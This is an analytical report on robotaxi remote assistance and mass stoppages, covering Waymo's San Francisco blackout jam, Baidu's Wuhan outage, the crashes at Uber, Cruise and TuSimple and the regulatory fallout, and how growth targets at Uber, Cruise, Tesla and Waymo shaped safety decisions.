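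Employing enough remote staff for the worst hour of the year would leave most of them idle the rest of the time. Any company that has people approve AI agents' actions would face the same expense. A badly managed queue makes matters worse. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some stalled robotaxis block others, so staff may need to free particular cars first. A system that treats every car separately may send help to one that another car is blocking.

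### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's automated driving system treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo introduced this check as a precaution during its early deployment and kept it as the fleet grew, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

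In a filing to the state's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) gave a timeline. It detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon, and its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests to remote staff rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stayed at dark intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking the cars or calling them back to its depots.

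City records suggest that the trouble started earlier. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that firefighters sent to the failed substation at 2:18 p.m. found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it. Dispatchers began calling Waymo's emergency line at around 3 p.m. Both accounts can be right, because Waymo was describing how its cars handled dark signals, while the city was counting any car in the way.

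Waymo initially withheld the number of stalled cars as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In its January filing, Waymo reported that 829 cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, later mistook the number of stops for the number of cars and reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

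More than 96% of the 1,593 stops ended when the car drove on by itself, though Waymo did not say how many of those cars had first needed a remote worker's answer. People had to retrieve the rest. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives Waymo's count of 62 retrievals by its roadside crews or tow trucks, plus two cars that emergency workers moved. Some of the stops were ordinary traffic delays, so the total overstates the failures. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that same day.

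The few bad stops still did considerable harm. One stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved Waymos blocking public transit. The largest share of incidents came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides. Ending the service did not clear the streets, because the cars still had to get through the same intersections to leave.

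The emergency line failed at the same time as the cars' own queue. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo had some warning, because on June 8, 2025, dispatchers had made five calls totaling 38 minutes without an effective response.

Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that Koopman called the blackout an "operational management failure" in handling many requests at once. That is fair, but the automated driving system's design also contributed, because nobody had removed or limited the confirmation check before hundreds of cars could use it in one evening.

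Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests to remote staff. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which lets cars cross dark traffic signals there with fewer confirmations. Waymo also gets an alert when requests suddenly increase. At a city hearing in March, Waymo described more training for its hotline staff and a system for prioritizing urgent problems, according to SFCTA. Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote workers to cars, how long stalled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have more capacity.

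Having the cars ask remote staff for help less often should prevent a repeat of this jam, but it won't help if something else confuses the cars. It also removes a human check. How safe that is depends on how often workers used to tell a car not to go, which is one of the figures Waymo refused to give Markey. Since July 1, 2026, California has required remote staff to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, which addresses one part of the problem.

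### Other mass stoppages

The largest confirmed case in China happened in Wuhan on March 31, 2026. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that cars from Baidu's Apollo Go service were blocking roads (Caixin Global, *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026). A traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Police reported no injuries, although *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions online videos of cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

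A passenger named Lu was stuck for nearly two hours in the middle of an elevated ring road, with trucks speeding past on both sides. He filmed the car's help line repeatedly hanging up on him, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*.

Police blamed a suspected "system failure," which does not identify the system. The sudden stops suggest, but do not prove, that the cars more likely lost something they all depended on than got stuck behind a slowly growing backlog of questions for remote staff. Passenger support also seems to have been overwhelmed, judging by Lu's calls. In both cities, the event that stopped the cars also made it harder to reach anyone who could help.

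Remote staff depend on a connection to the car, and that connection can fail. In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stalled together in San Francisco's North Beach, and the company blamed a music festival for overloading the mobile network. Remote staff can also do little for a car with no power. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymos idling in San Francisco gridlock around the July 2026 holiday ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours.

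### When the worker is wrong

On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No," and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop, four of them before the Waymo did.

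Waymo had already changed its software to stop its cars from passing school buses. This time the car stopped correctly, and a remote worker introduced the error. Markey's office raised the possibility that the worker lacked a US license or saw an outdated picture. The worker was in Novi, Michigan, so staffing abroad was not to blame. Ordinary network delay is also unlikely to explain the error, since the stop arms were still out when the car drove past. The NTSB has not yet determined a cause.

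The companies told Markey in their letters that the ADS would reject unsafe advice. This protection is much stronger when the sensors can check the advice. If a worker suggests a path through a parked car, for example, the sensors can show that the path is blocked. But the Austin car requested help because its ADS could not answer the question confidently, so the ADS had little basis for overruling the worker's reply. Sending each question to two workers would help if their mistakes were independent, but it would double the workload, and an unclear camera image could mislead both.

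Waymo reported an earlier mistake of this kind from January 2024, when one of its cars ran a red light after a remote worker gave it a wrong command. A moped rider entering the intersection lost control and fell but did not hit the car.

Remote assistants at least avoid one known weakness of human backup, because they answer specific questions instead of watching a screen for hours in case something goes wrong. Uber's safety driver failed at that kind of monitoring in 2018. Fatigue still matters. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work.

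### Whether the cars are really autonomous

Markey's office argues that frequent human help undermines the companies' claims of autonomy, even if nobody steers the cars remotely. Peña told the Senate that Waymo's remote staff "provide guidance" and that the car is always in charge of the driving.

The companies are right that remote staff don't control the cars. A worker who answers a question every few miles cannot be steering or braking, and crash avoidance happens too fast for remote advice to help. Waymo's safety record therefore mostly reflects the performance of its ADS. But cars that do all their own driving can still depend on people to finish their trips, and the companies have withheld the figures that would show how much they do.

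Smith proposes a more precise test based on what the car does while it waits. A car that keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition is Level 4, but one that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not is arguably only Level 3, which requires a person to be available to take over. By that standard, Waymo's cars fell short of Level 4 at some intersections during the blackout.

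Waymo told Markey that a car that loses contact with remote staff can keep driving until it finds a place to pull over. The cars in San Francisco may have failed to do this because they were still connected and the answer was only late. An operator could address this by setting a time limit, after which the car treats a late answer as a lost connection and looks for a place to pull over. The limit would have to allow for hundreds of cars looking for somewhere to stop at the same time.

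## How severe crashes ended programs at Uber, Cruise and TuSimple

Pulling over is usually safer than waiting in a traffic lane, but it can do serious harm. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath. General Motors (GM), Cruise's majority owner, ended the robotaxi program 14 months later. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian. The trucking company TuSimple left the United States after one of its trucks swerved into a highway barrier. The crashes may not fully explain why these programs ended, because each program continued for more than a year after its crash and each company had other troubles.

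### Uber in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own ADS hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her. Investigators reconstructed how the ADS had classified her in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

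| Seconds before impact | How the ADS classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's way |
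| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The ADS first detected her from about 350 feet away, far more than the car needed to stop, but its rules for predicting movement delayed its response. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along it and that an unknown object would stay still. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was walking across the road. Uber's engineers also had not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk.

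Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing mid-block. Uber had trained the drivers for this hazard with motorized dummies but had not prepared its software for it.

With 1.2 seconds left, the ADS detected that it was about to hit her. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second, so that it could rule out a false alarm or let the safety driver take over, but it didn't alert the safety driver when that second began. After that second, the ADS would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, which did nothing to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

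The ADS was also slow to build up braking. It could increase its deceleration by only 5 meters per second squared each second, up to a maximum of 7. Removing the pause alone would have helped little, because a full second of braking at that rate would have cut the car's speed by less than 6 miles per hour. Uber later quadrupled the rate, which would have raised the reduction to about 13 miles per hour.

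The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's engineers had set it to switch off whenever their ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car's brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, repeated the scenario with a real car and a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

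The last protection was the safety driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent about a third of the drive looking down and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

The agency named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause and said several contributing factors stemmed from Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The company had no safety department and no manager whose only job was safety. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It had a camera pointed at each safety driver but seldom reviewed the video. Its few checks had caught 18 people breaking its phone policy, so managers had reason to expect more violations.

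Listing the safety driver first among the causes understates Uber's part in the crash. The company removed the automatic braking and the second crew member, then relied on one person to watch for rare failures. The NTSB itself explains that people do this job very poorly and get worse at it as the system becomes more reliable. Uber's crash record also gave little warning. In 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and other incidents that its cars had while driving themselves, another vehicle had hit the test car.

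Uber stopped testing everywhere the next day. Arizona's governor suspended its testing there a week later, and Uber closed its Tempe operation in May. Over the following months, the company set up a separate safety department, kept Volvo's braking on, and changed the ADS to retain an object's past positions. It resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour. Uber reported that in a simulation of the Tempe crash, its updated software braked more than four seconds before the original impact. That check is useful but limited, because engineers who know exactly what went wrong can usually fix that one case.

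Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The unit survived for almost 33 months after the fatal crash. In 2019, a year after the crash, SoftBank, Toyota and the parts maker Denso paid $1 billion for about 14% of the unit, valuing it at about $7.25 billion (Chapman and Hull, 2020, *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*). But it was spending roughly $500 million a year and would have run out of money by the end of 2021. Investors had been urging Uber's chief executive to reconsider the project, and the company had promised a profit in 2021.

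The pandemic then cut Uber's revenue from rides. In December 2020 Uber agreed to hand the unit to Aurora and invest $400 million in that company, in return for a 26% stake. The Associated Press (2020) linked the sale to the drop in revenue. The deal valued the unit at $4 billion, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020), which cites Reuters.

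### Cruise in San Francisco

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan set off side by side from a green light. A woman was crossing the far side of the intersection against her signal. She cleared the robotaxi's lane, but oncoming traffic forced her to stop in front of the Nissan. The Nissan's driver hit her at about 22 miles per hour, throwing her into the robotaxi's path, and fled.

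Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with much of Exponent's blacked out. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines them into one timeline and is more critical of the car than either firm was.

The robotaxi had sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while the woman was still in its lane, because the ADS predicted she would leave the lane before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The ADS then predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could lead to a collision, but did not account for that possibility. One of its cameras recorded the Nissan hitting her. The ADS soon lost track of her and began to accelerate gently.

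The pedestrian entered the robotaxi's lane 21.5 feet ahead of the car, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that the car would not have hit her if it had braked at that moment. The automated driving system sent its braking command about half a second later, and the car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour.

According to Exponent, a human driver could not have reacted within that half-second either. But this comparison, like Waymo's after the Santa Monica collision, measures reaction time from too late a point. Some drivers would have braked when they saw the Nissan hit her, nearly three seconds before the robotaxi did. Cruise employees called it "unrealistic" to expect the ADS to track a pedestrian through such an event. Koopman replies that a crash in the next lane is a clear warning of danger, even if nobody can predict where the victim will land.

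### The drag

This crash stood out much more because of what the robotaxi did next. After any collision, its software estimated what the car had hit, where and how severely, and chose a response. Unless it recognized an object as a vehicle, it treated the object as a possible pedestrian, so it had already allowed for the possibility of having hit a person. But the woman was low and close to the car, largely out of its lidar's view, and the software wrongly recorded a side impact. It decided to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition.

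The car stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It could have gone as far as 100 feet, and stopped early only because her body was making one wheel spin, which the ADS classified as a mechanical fault. Her legs were visible in a side camera's footage throughout.

Exponent found no broken part or software malfunction. The fault was in the design, which allowed the car to move before the person's location was known. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have realized there had been an impact and stopped to investigate. Moving to reach a minimal risk condition can be more dangerous than staying put.

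Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already dragging her. Koopman's follow-up paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), argues that waiting for their confirmation before moving would have prevented the dragging. Waiting would have blocked a lane for perhaps a minute or two. Koopman suspects that complaints about stranded robotaxis had pushed Cruise to move its cars out of the way quickly. That is plausible, given how angry San Francisco officials were about blocked streets, but neither outside firm examined it.

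Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month to change how they behaved after a collision.

### What Cruise told regulators

Remote assistance contractors had watched the car pull over, and one had heard the bumps. Nobody passed this on to the team handling the crisis, which classed the crash as minor for the first two hours. Cruise's leaders spent the night trying to correct news stories that blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan.

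An engineer worked out at 3:45 a.m. that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 Cruise employees knew this by the time the company met the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's DMV that morning. Staff planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself," but the presenter's home internet connection made it freeze or go blank, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had dragged the woman. Only the city's transport, police and fire officials, who met Cruise that afternoon, saw the video clearly and asked about it.

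That day Cruise also showed reporters a clip that ended before the drag. Its written report to NHTSA also omitted the drag, as did a second report eight days later. A paralegal drafted the first report, but Koopman found messages in which Cruise's deputy general counsel and its communications director approved the text.

Software engineer Dan Luu, who published detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, highlights another decision from that afternoon. Safety and engineering staff asked whether Cruise should ground its fleet, and the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer said no. Vogt called the crash extremely rare and pointed to Cruise's overall safety record. It was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. But every car had the same software, and the safety record could not show whether others would also drive off with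 someone underneath.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Quinn Emanuel called this a "self-inflicted wound" and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to mislead anyone. Its best evidence was that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video on October 3, which Cruise would have been unlikely to do if it were hiding the drag from California. But the DMV did not receive the video until ten days later, and two senior employees had been relieved that the DMV had not noticed the drag.

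The lawyers interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators, and their clients were Cruise and GM. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, adds that their report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. Their finding on intent also looks weaker because Cruise admitted in November 2024 to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). A company may accept such a charge to avoid a trial, but the charge went further than Quinn Emanuel's finding.

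Luu argues that much of what the lawyers condemned is normal at technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most of them would have been. If so, Cruise's staff were following the habits of an industry that rarely has to explain injuries to regulators.

Cruise paid a $500,000 fine in the criminal case, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if the company met their conditions for three years. NHTSA had imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 over the incomplete reports, and California's utilities regulator had imposed a $112,500 penalty. The three totaled about $2.1 million, which is less than one day's share of the more than $1 billion a year that GM later expected to save by closing the robotaxi business.

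The other consequences were much heavier. Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). During 2024 the company put cars back on the road in several cities, but only with safety drivers. On December 10, 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion since 2016. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and moved Cruise's engineers to work on driver assistance for its own cars.

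### TuSimple in Arizona

TuSimple developed self-driving trucks. On April 6, 2022, one of them was on Interstate 10 in Tucson with a safety driver and an engineer on board when it suddenly turned left, crossed a lane and hit a concrete barrier. The safety driver grabbed the wheel in time to limit the damage to a scrape, and nobody was hurt.

TuSimple blamed human error. According to Transport Topics' *TuSimple Cleared by FMCSA Over 2022 Arizona Incident*, the two people on board had re-engaged the ADS without completing all the necessary steps. The company also told NHTSA that the computer had not been initialized and nobody should have tried to activate the ADS, Heavy Duty Trucking reports.

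An internal company report gave the more worrying explanation that the truck had carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old and should have been erased. A truck traveling at 65 miles per hour covers about 2.7 miles in that time, so the command could have been meant for a different stretch of road. Specialists told the Wall Street Journal, whose article the AI Incident Database reproduces, that the episode pointed to fundamental problems with the technology.

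They had the better argument. The crew made a mistake, but it caused a crash only because the ADS could start without being ready and then execute an old command. Simple software checks can prevent both, by blocking engagement until every component reports that it is ready and rejecting any steering command more than a fraction of a second old. TuSimple itself later added automatic checks before the ADS could engage, which is hard to reconcile with blaming the crash on human error alone.

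According to TuSimple (2023), the federal trucking regulator closed its investigation without a penalty, and NHTSA did not open one. FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash* describes the company as "in the clear." That is true of enforcement, but closing a case without a penalty does not mean the agency found the design sound.

By then the company was in a different crisis. In October 2022 TuSimple's board fired its chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, during an inquiry into whether staff had shared confidential technology with Hydron, a truck start-up with operations in China. Another TuSimple founder had set up Hydron, and federal agencies were reportedly looking into the relationship between the two companies. Hou denied wrongdoing. Within weeks the founders used their voting power to remove most of the board, and in December the truck maker Navistar ended its partnership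 with TuSimple. A year later the company announced that it was winding down its US business and moving its focus to Asia.

### Whether the crashes were to blame

The table sets the three cases beside two operators that continued after incidents.

| Company | Worst injury | Official response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, March 2018 | Pedestrian killed | Arizona suspended testing after 8 days | Sold the unit 33 months later |
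| Cruise, October 2023 | Pedestrian severely injured | California suspended its driverless permits after 22 days | GM ended the program 14 months later |
| TuSimple, April 2022 | None | Investigation closed without penalty | Announced its US exit 20 months later |
| Pony.ai, October 2021 | None | California suspended its driverless testing permit | Still operating, mostly in China |
| Waymo, January 2026 | Child with minor injuries | Two federal investigations | Still operating |

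TuSimple is the weakest example of a crash ending a program. Its crash injured nobody and didn't lead to the loss of a permit, while the fight over control of the company drove away an essential partner. The crash did draw attention to TuSimple's technology at a bad time, but a well-run company would probably have recovered from a crash that only scraped a truck.

It is less clear whether the crash ended Uber's program. Investors who paid $1 billion for a share of the unit in 2019 evidently did not think it had. But when the NTSB adopted its report, 20 months after the crash, Uber was still confined to its one-mile loop and was spending heavily with no product close to release. The delay caused by the crash may therefore have contributed to the sale, because Uber had no time to spare once the pandemic arrived.

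Cruise's crash led directly to the loss of its permits and then of GM's support, but it is still disputed whether the crash itself or Cruise's incomplete account of it mattered more. Koopman thinks poor communication was arguably the main reason Cruise had to stop operating. The timing offers some support, because the DMV knew from the first day that a Cruise car had badly injured a woman, yet it let the fleet run for three more weeks and acted only after learning that the car had dragged her. But it learned at about the same time that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging, and either discovery could justify a suspension. Cruise itself describes the failure to disclose as only part of the DMV's stated reasons.

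Uber's experience also suggests that honesty might not have saved the permits. Arizona suspended Uber's testing within eight days of Herzberg's death, even though nobody had accused the company of hiding how she died.

Losing a permit does not always end a program either. Pony.ai lost its California driverless permit after a much milder crash but could keep growing in China. Cruise lost its main market and chose to stop driverless service everywhere else. It then depended entirely on GM, a carmaker with other uses for more than $1 billion a year. By contrast, Alphabet has funded Waymo since 2009, through long periods with little revenue.

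Owners have also ended programs for reasons other than a severe crash. Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo AI, their joint self-driving company, in October 2022, and it closed. Ford had decided that driver assistance would pay off sooner, much as GM did two years later. GM might therefore have eventually abandoned Cruise even without a severe crash, though probably not as early as 2024 if the service had still been carrying passengers and growing.

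None of the surviving programs has had a crash quite like Uber's or Cruise's, so their survival is not a fair test of how much a crash matters. Other drivers caused the fatal collisions that involved Waymo's cars in 2025, and the girl hit by a Waymo car in Santa Monica walked to the curb. Tesla has kept operating after several deaths in cars using its driver-assistance system, beginning with one in Williston, Florida, in 2016. But a human was legally driving those cars, and the NTSB included the Williston driver's inattention in the probable cause of that crash. Nobody knows whether Waymo could keep its permits and its owner's support if one of its driverless cars clearly caused a death.

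A company's most direct control is over how it responds after a crash. After the Santa Monica collision, a Waymo remote worker called 911, and the company says it contacted NHTSA the same day. Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise had called 911 after its 2023 crash; a bystander did. If Cruise had told every agency on October 3 that its car had dragged the pedestrian, it might still have lost its permits. But it would then have had to convince regulators only that it had fixed its cars, not also that they could trust its reports.

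## Competition and growth targets

Cruise was opening cities faster than any American rival when one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. People who blame competition for such failures usually say that investors reward visible progress, such as a new city or a driverless ride, and that managers turn these milestones into deadlines. Staff who have to meet a deadline may then test less or play down warnings. The best evidence for this explanation comes from Uber, because a lawsuit, a fatal crash and several leaks made its internal documents public.

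### Uber's attempt to catch Waymo

Waymo sued Uber in 2017 for allegedly stealing its technology. At the trial in February 2018, Uber's former chief executive, Travis Kalanick, testified that he had believed Uber was lagging and had planned to catch up by hiring a star Waymo engineer, Anthony Levandowski. He had promised Levandowski and his team nearly $600 million if they met technical milestones, according to Reuters' *Kalanick takes the stand in Waymo trial* (2018). Waymo's lawyer also read out meeting notes that included "The golden time is over, it's war time" (Transport Topics' *Uber's Kalanick*). The lawyer would have chosen the most damaging lines, but Kalanick himself testified about the payments and his worry that Uber was lagging.

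Kalanick's successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, considered closing the project. Autofile (2018) reports that managers were under pressure to impress senior executives and offer a driverless service by the end of 2018. But the cars were far from ready. Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash* summarizes internal documents showing that in March 2018, Uber was missing its target of 13 miles between safety-driver interventions. Waymo had averaged almost 5,600 miles the year before. The companies drove on different roads and may have counted interventions differently, but that could hardly explain a more than 400-fold gap.

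Business Insider found from internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees that managers also had an earlier deadline, a demonstration ride for Khosrowshahi planned for about April 2018. In November 2017, the product team asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride at a public demonstration planned for the end of 2018. Two days later, engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve sharply in an emergency.

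Some employees thought the decision on braking was connected to the demonstration, since a car that never brakes hard gives a smoother ride. But the engineers gave safety as the reason in their email, writing that an abrupt maneuver could cause a crash if the safety driver did not take over and other drivers were not paying attention. Uber gave the NTSB much the same reason. The timing is suspicious, but it does not prove that the demonstration led to the decision.

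The link is much clearer for Uber's decision to cut from two people to one in each test car, which let it run more cars. Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the second person's job simple enough for the driver to also do. The change doubled the miles that two safety drivers could log, according to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reports that Uber made the change despite some employees' safety concerns. One engineer compared the extra tablet work to drivers looking at their phones for 10% to 15% of the time.

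A second operator in the car would probably have noticed that the safety driver in Tempe was watching television, and might well have prevented the death. Uber had stopped assigning a second operator because it wanted more test miles.

Bonuses are a weaker explanation. Uber paid some staff for reaching milestones quickly, and one former engineer blamed that for all the bad behavior in the unit. Uber replied that only a few people had such bonuses and that it had ended them, but it admitted that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives." If managers judge a car by how far it drives without help, a safety driver may hesitate to take over. But the company gave safety drivers bonuses for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*. The driver in the Tempe crash had earned one a few months earlier, and neither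 kind of bonus explains why she was looking at her phone.

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in testing operations, emailed seven executives and lawyers to warn that the test cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage" and that Uber had not trained its safety drivers properly and kept some who made repeated mistakes (The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*). Miller usually blamed the safety drivers or the technology for the accidents, but the NTSB found that other vehicles had caused most of the collisions it counted. The two accounts may cover different events, since the NTSB counted only collisions that happened while the cars were driving themselves. Five days is too short to show that executives ignored Miller, but employees had been objecting to the single-driver policy for months.

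### Cruise's billion-dollar target

General Motors told investors in 2021 that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. The target for 2025 was $1 billion. Cruise began 2023 with small services in San Francisco, Phoenix and Austin. By October it had added Houston and was preparing or testing in many other cities, including Dallas, Miami and Nashville. In August, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, California's DMV had asked the company to halve its active San Francisco fleet, but Cruise kept expanding elsewhere.

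Employees had a financial interest in this growth because part of their pay was in Cruise shares, which General Motors regularly offered to buy at a price based on the company's estimated value. Launching in a new city could raise that value. However, this kind of pay is common at start-ups, and it also gave employees a reason to avoid disasters, since a grounded fleet would probably lower the value of their shares.

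Cruise insiders told the New York Times in November 2023 that the company had put speed ahead of safety, and that its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated Lyft. Their testimony is useful evidence of the company's priorities, but they spoke after the crash, when many people had reason to blame Vogt.

No published document shows that the revenue target caused the software fault behind the dragging. It is more plausible that the target influenced the decision not to ground the fleet the next day, but Vogt gave a different reason, so this remains an inference.

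### Tesla's launch in Austin

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin on June 22, 2025, with about a dozen Model Y cars and an employee in the front seat of each, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). A group of Texas lawmakers had asked the company to wait until September, when a new state law on driverless cars would take effect. Within days, NHTSA asked Tesla about videos that appeared to show its cars breaking traffic laws.

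Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has an unusually explicit financial incentive to add robotaxis quickly. In November 2025, the company's shareholders approved a pay package for him in which one of the milestones is a million robotaxis in commercial operation.

Even so, Tesla removed its in-car monitors slowly. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reports that Tesla began offering some rides without a monitor in January 2026, but that the Austin fleet did not appear to be driving without them until August. That was 14 months after the launch and well after Musk's deadlines. If pressure alone had set the schedule, Tesla would have removed the monitors much sooner.

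Tesla took the next step faster. In early September, it began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel for a monitor to take. NHTSA said a day later that it was evaluating the rollout (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). The agency planned to review the process and data behind Tesla's certification that the car meets federal standards (Holt, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab is under federal investigation almost immediately after hitting the streets*).

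Tesla's disclosures make it hard to tell whether its robotaxi service has become safer or more dangerous as it has grown. In the service's first months, Tesla had NHTSA withhold the written descriptions of its crashes as confidential business information, while Waymo's were public. More detail has since become public, including four Tesla reports in July 2026, one of which Tesla classed as a collision involving a remote operator (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*).

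Motorhead (2026), a newsletter often critical of Tesla, argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that the company's robotaxi crashes have recently risen faster than its miles. Removing the monitors, who had been preventing some crashes, could explain this. But there have been few crashes, and Tesla has not published a clear count of miles without a monitor, so the claim is only weak evidence that Tesla expanded too soon.

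### Waymo's million rides a week

Waymo aimed to provide more than a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. The latest national figure, from September, is still "more than 500,000." *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyzes the more detailed data published by California's regulator. The table shows the national and California figures alongside the year's main interruptions.

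| 2026 | Rides a week, all cities | Rides a week, California | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Over 400,000 | | |
| April | | 330,400 at the peak | Limits on driving in flood conditions |
| May | 500,000 | | Freeway service and Atlanta paused |
| June | | About 315,000 | Construction-zone recall |
| July and August | | About 288,000 | Freeway service returned gradually |
| September | Over 500,000 | About 357,000 | |
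| November | | | Freeway service stopped again |

Waymo would have needed to nearly double its rides in the last three months of the year to reach a million, and it suspended freeway rides halfway through. Freeways matter commercially because they make airport trips and long rides practical. The Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026) describes them as important to the company's expansion.

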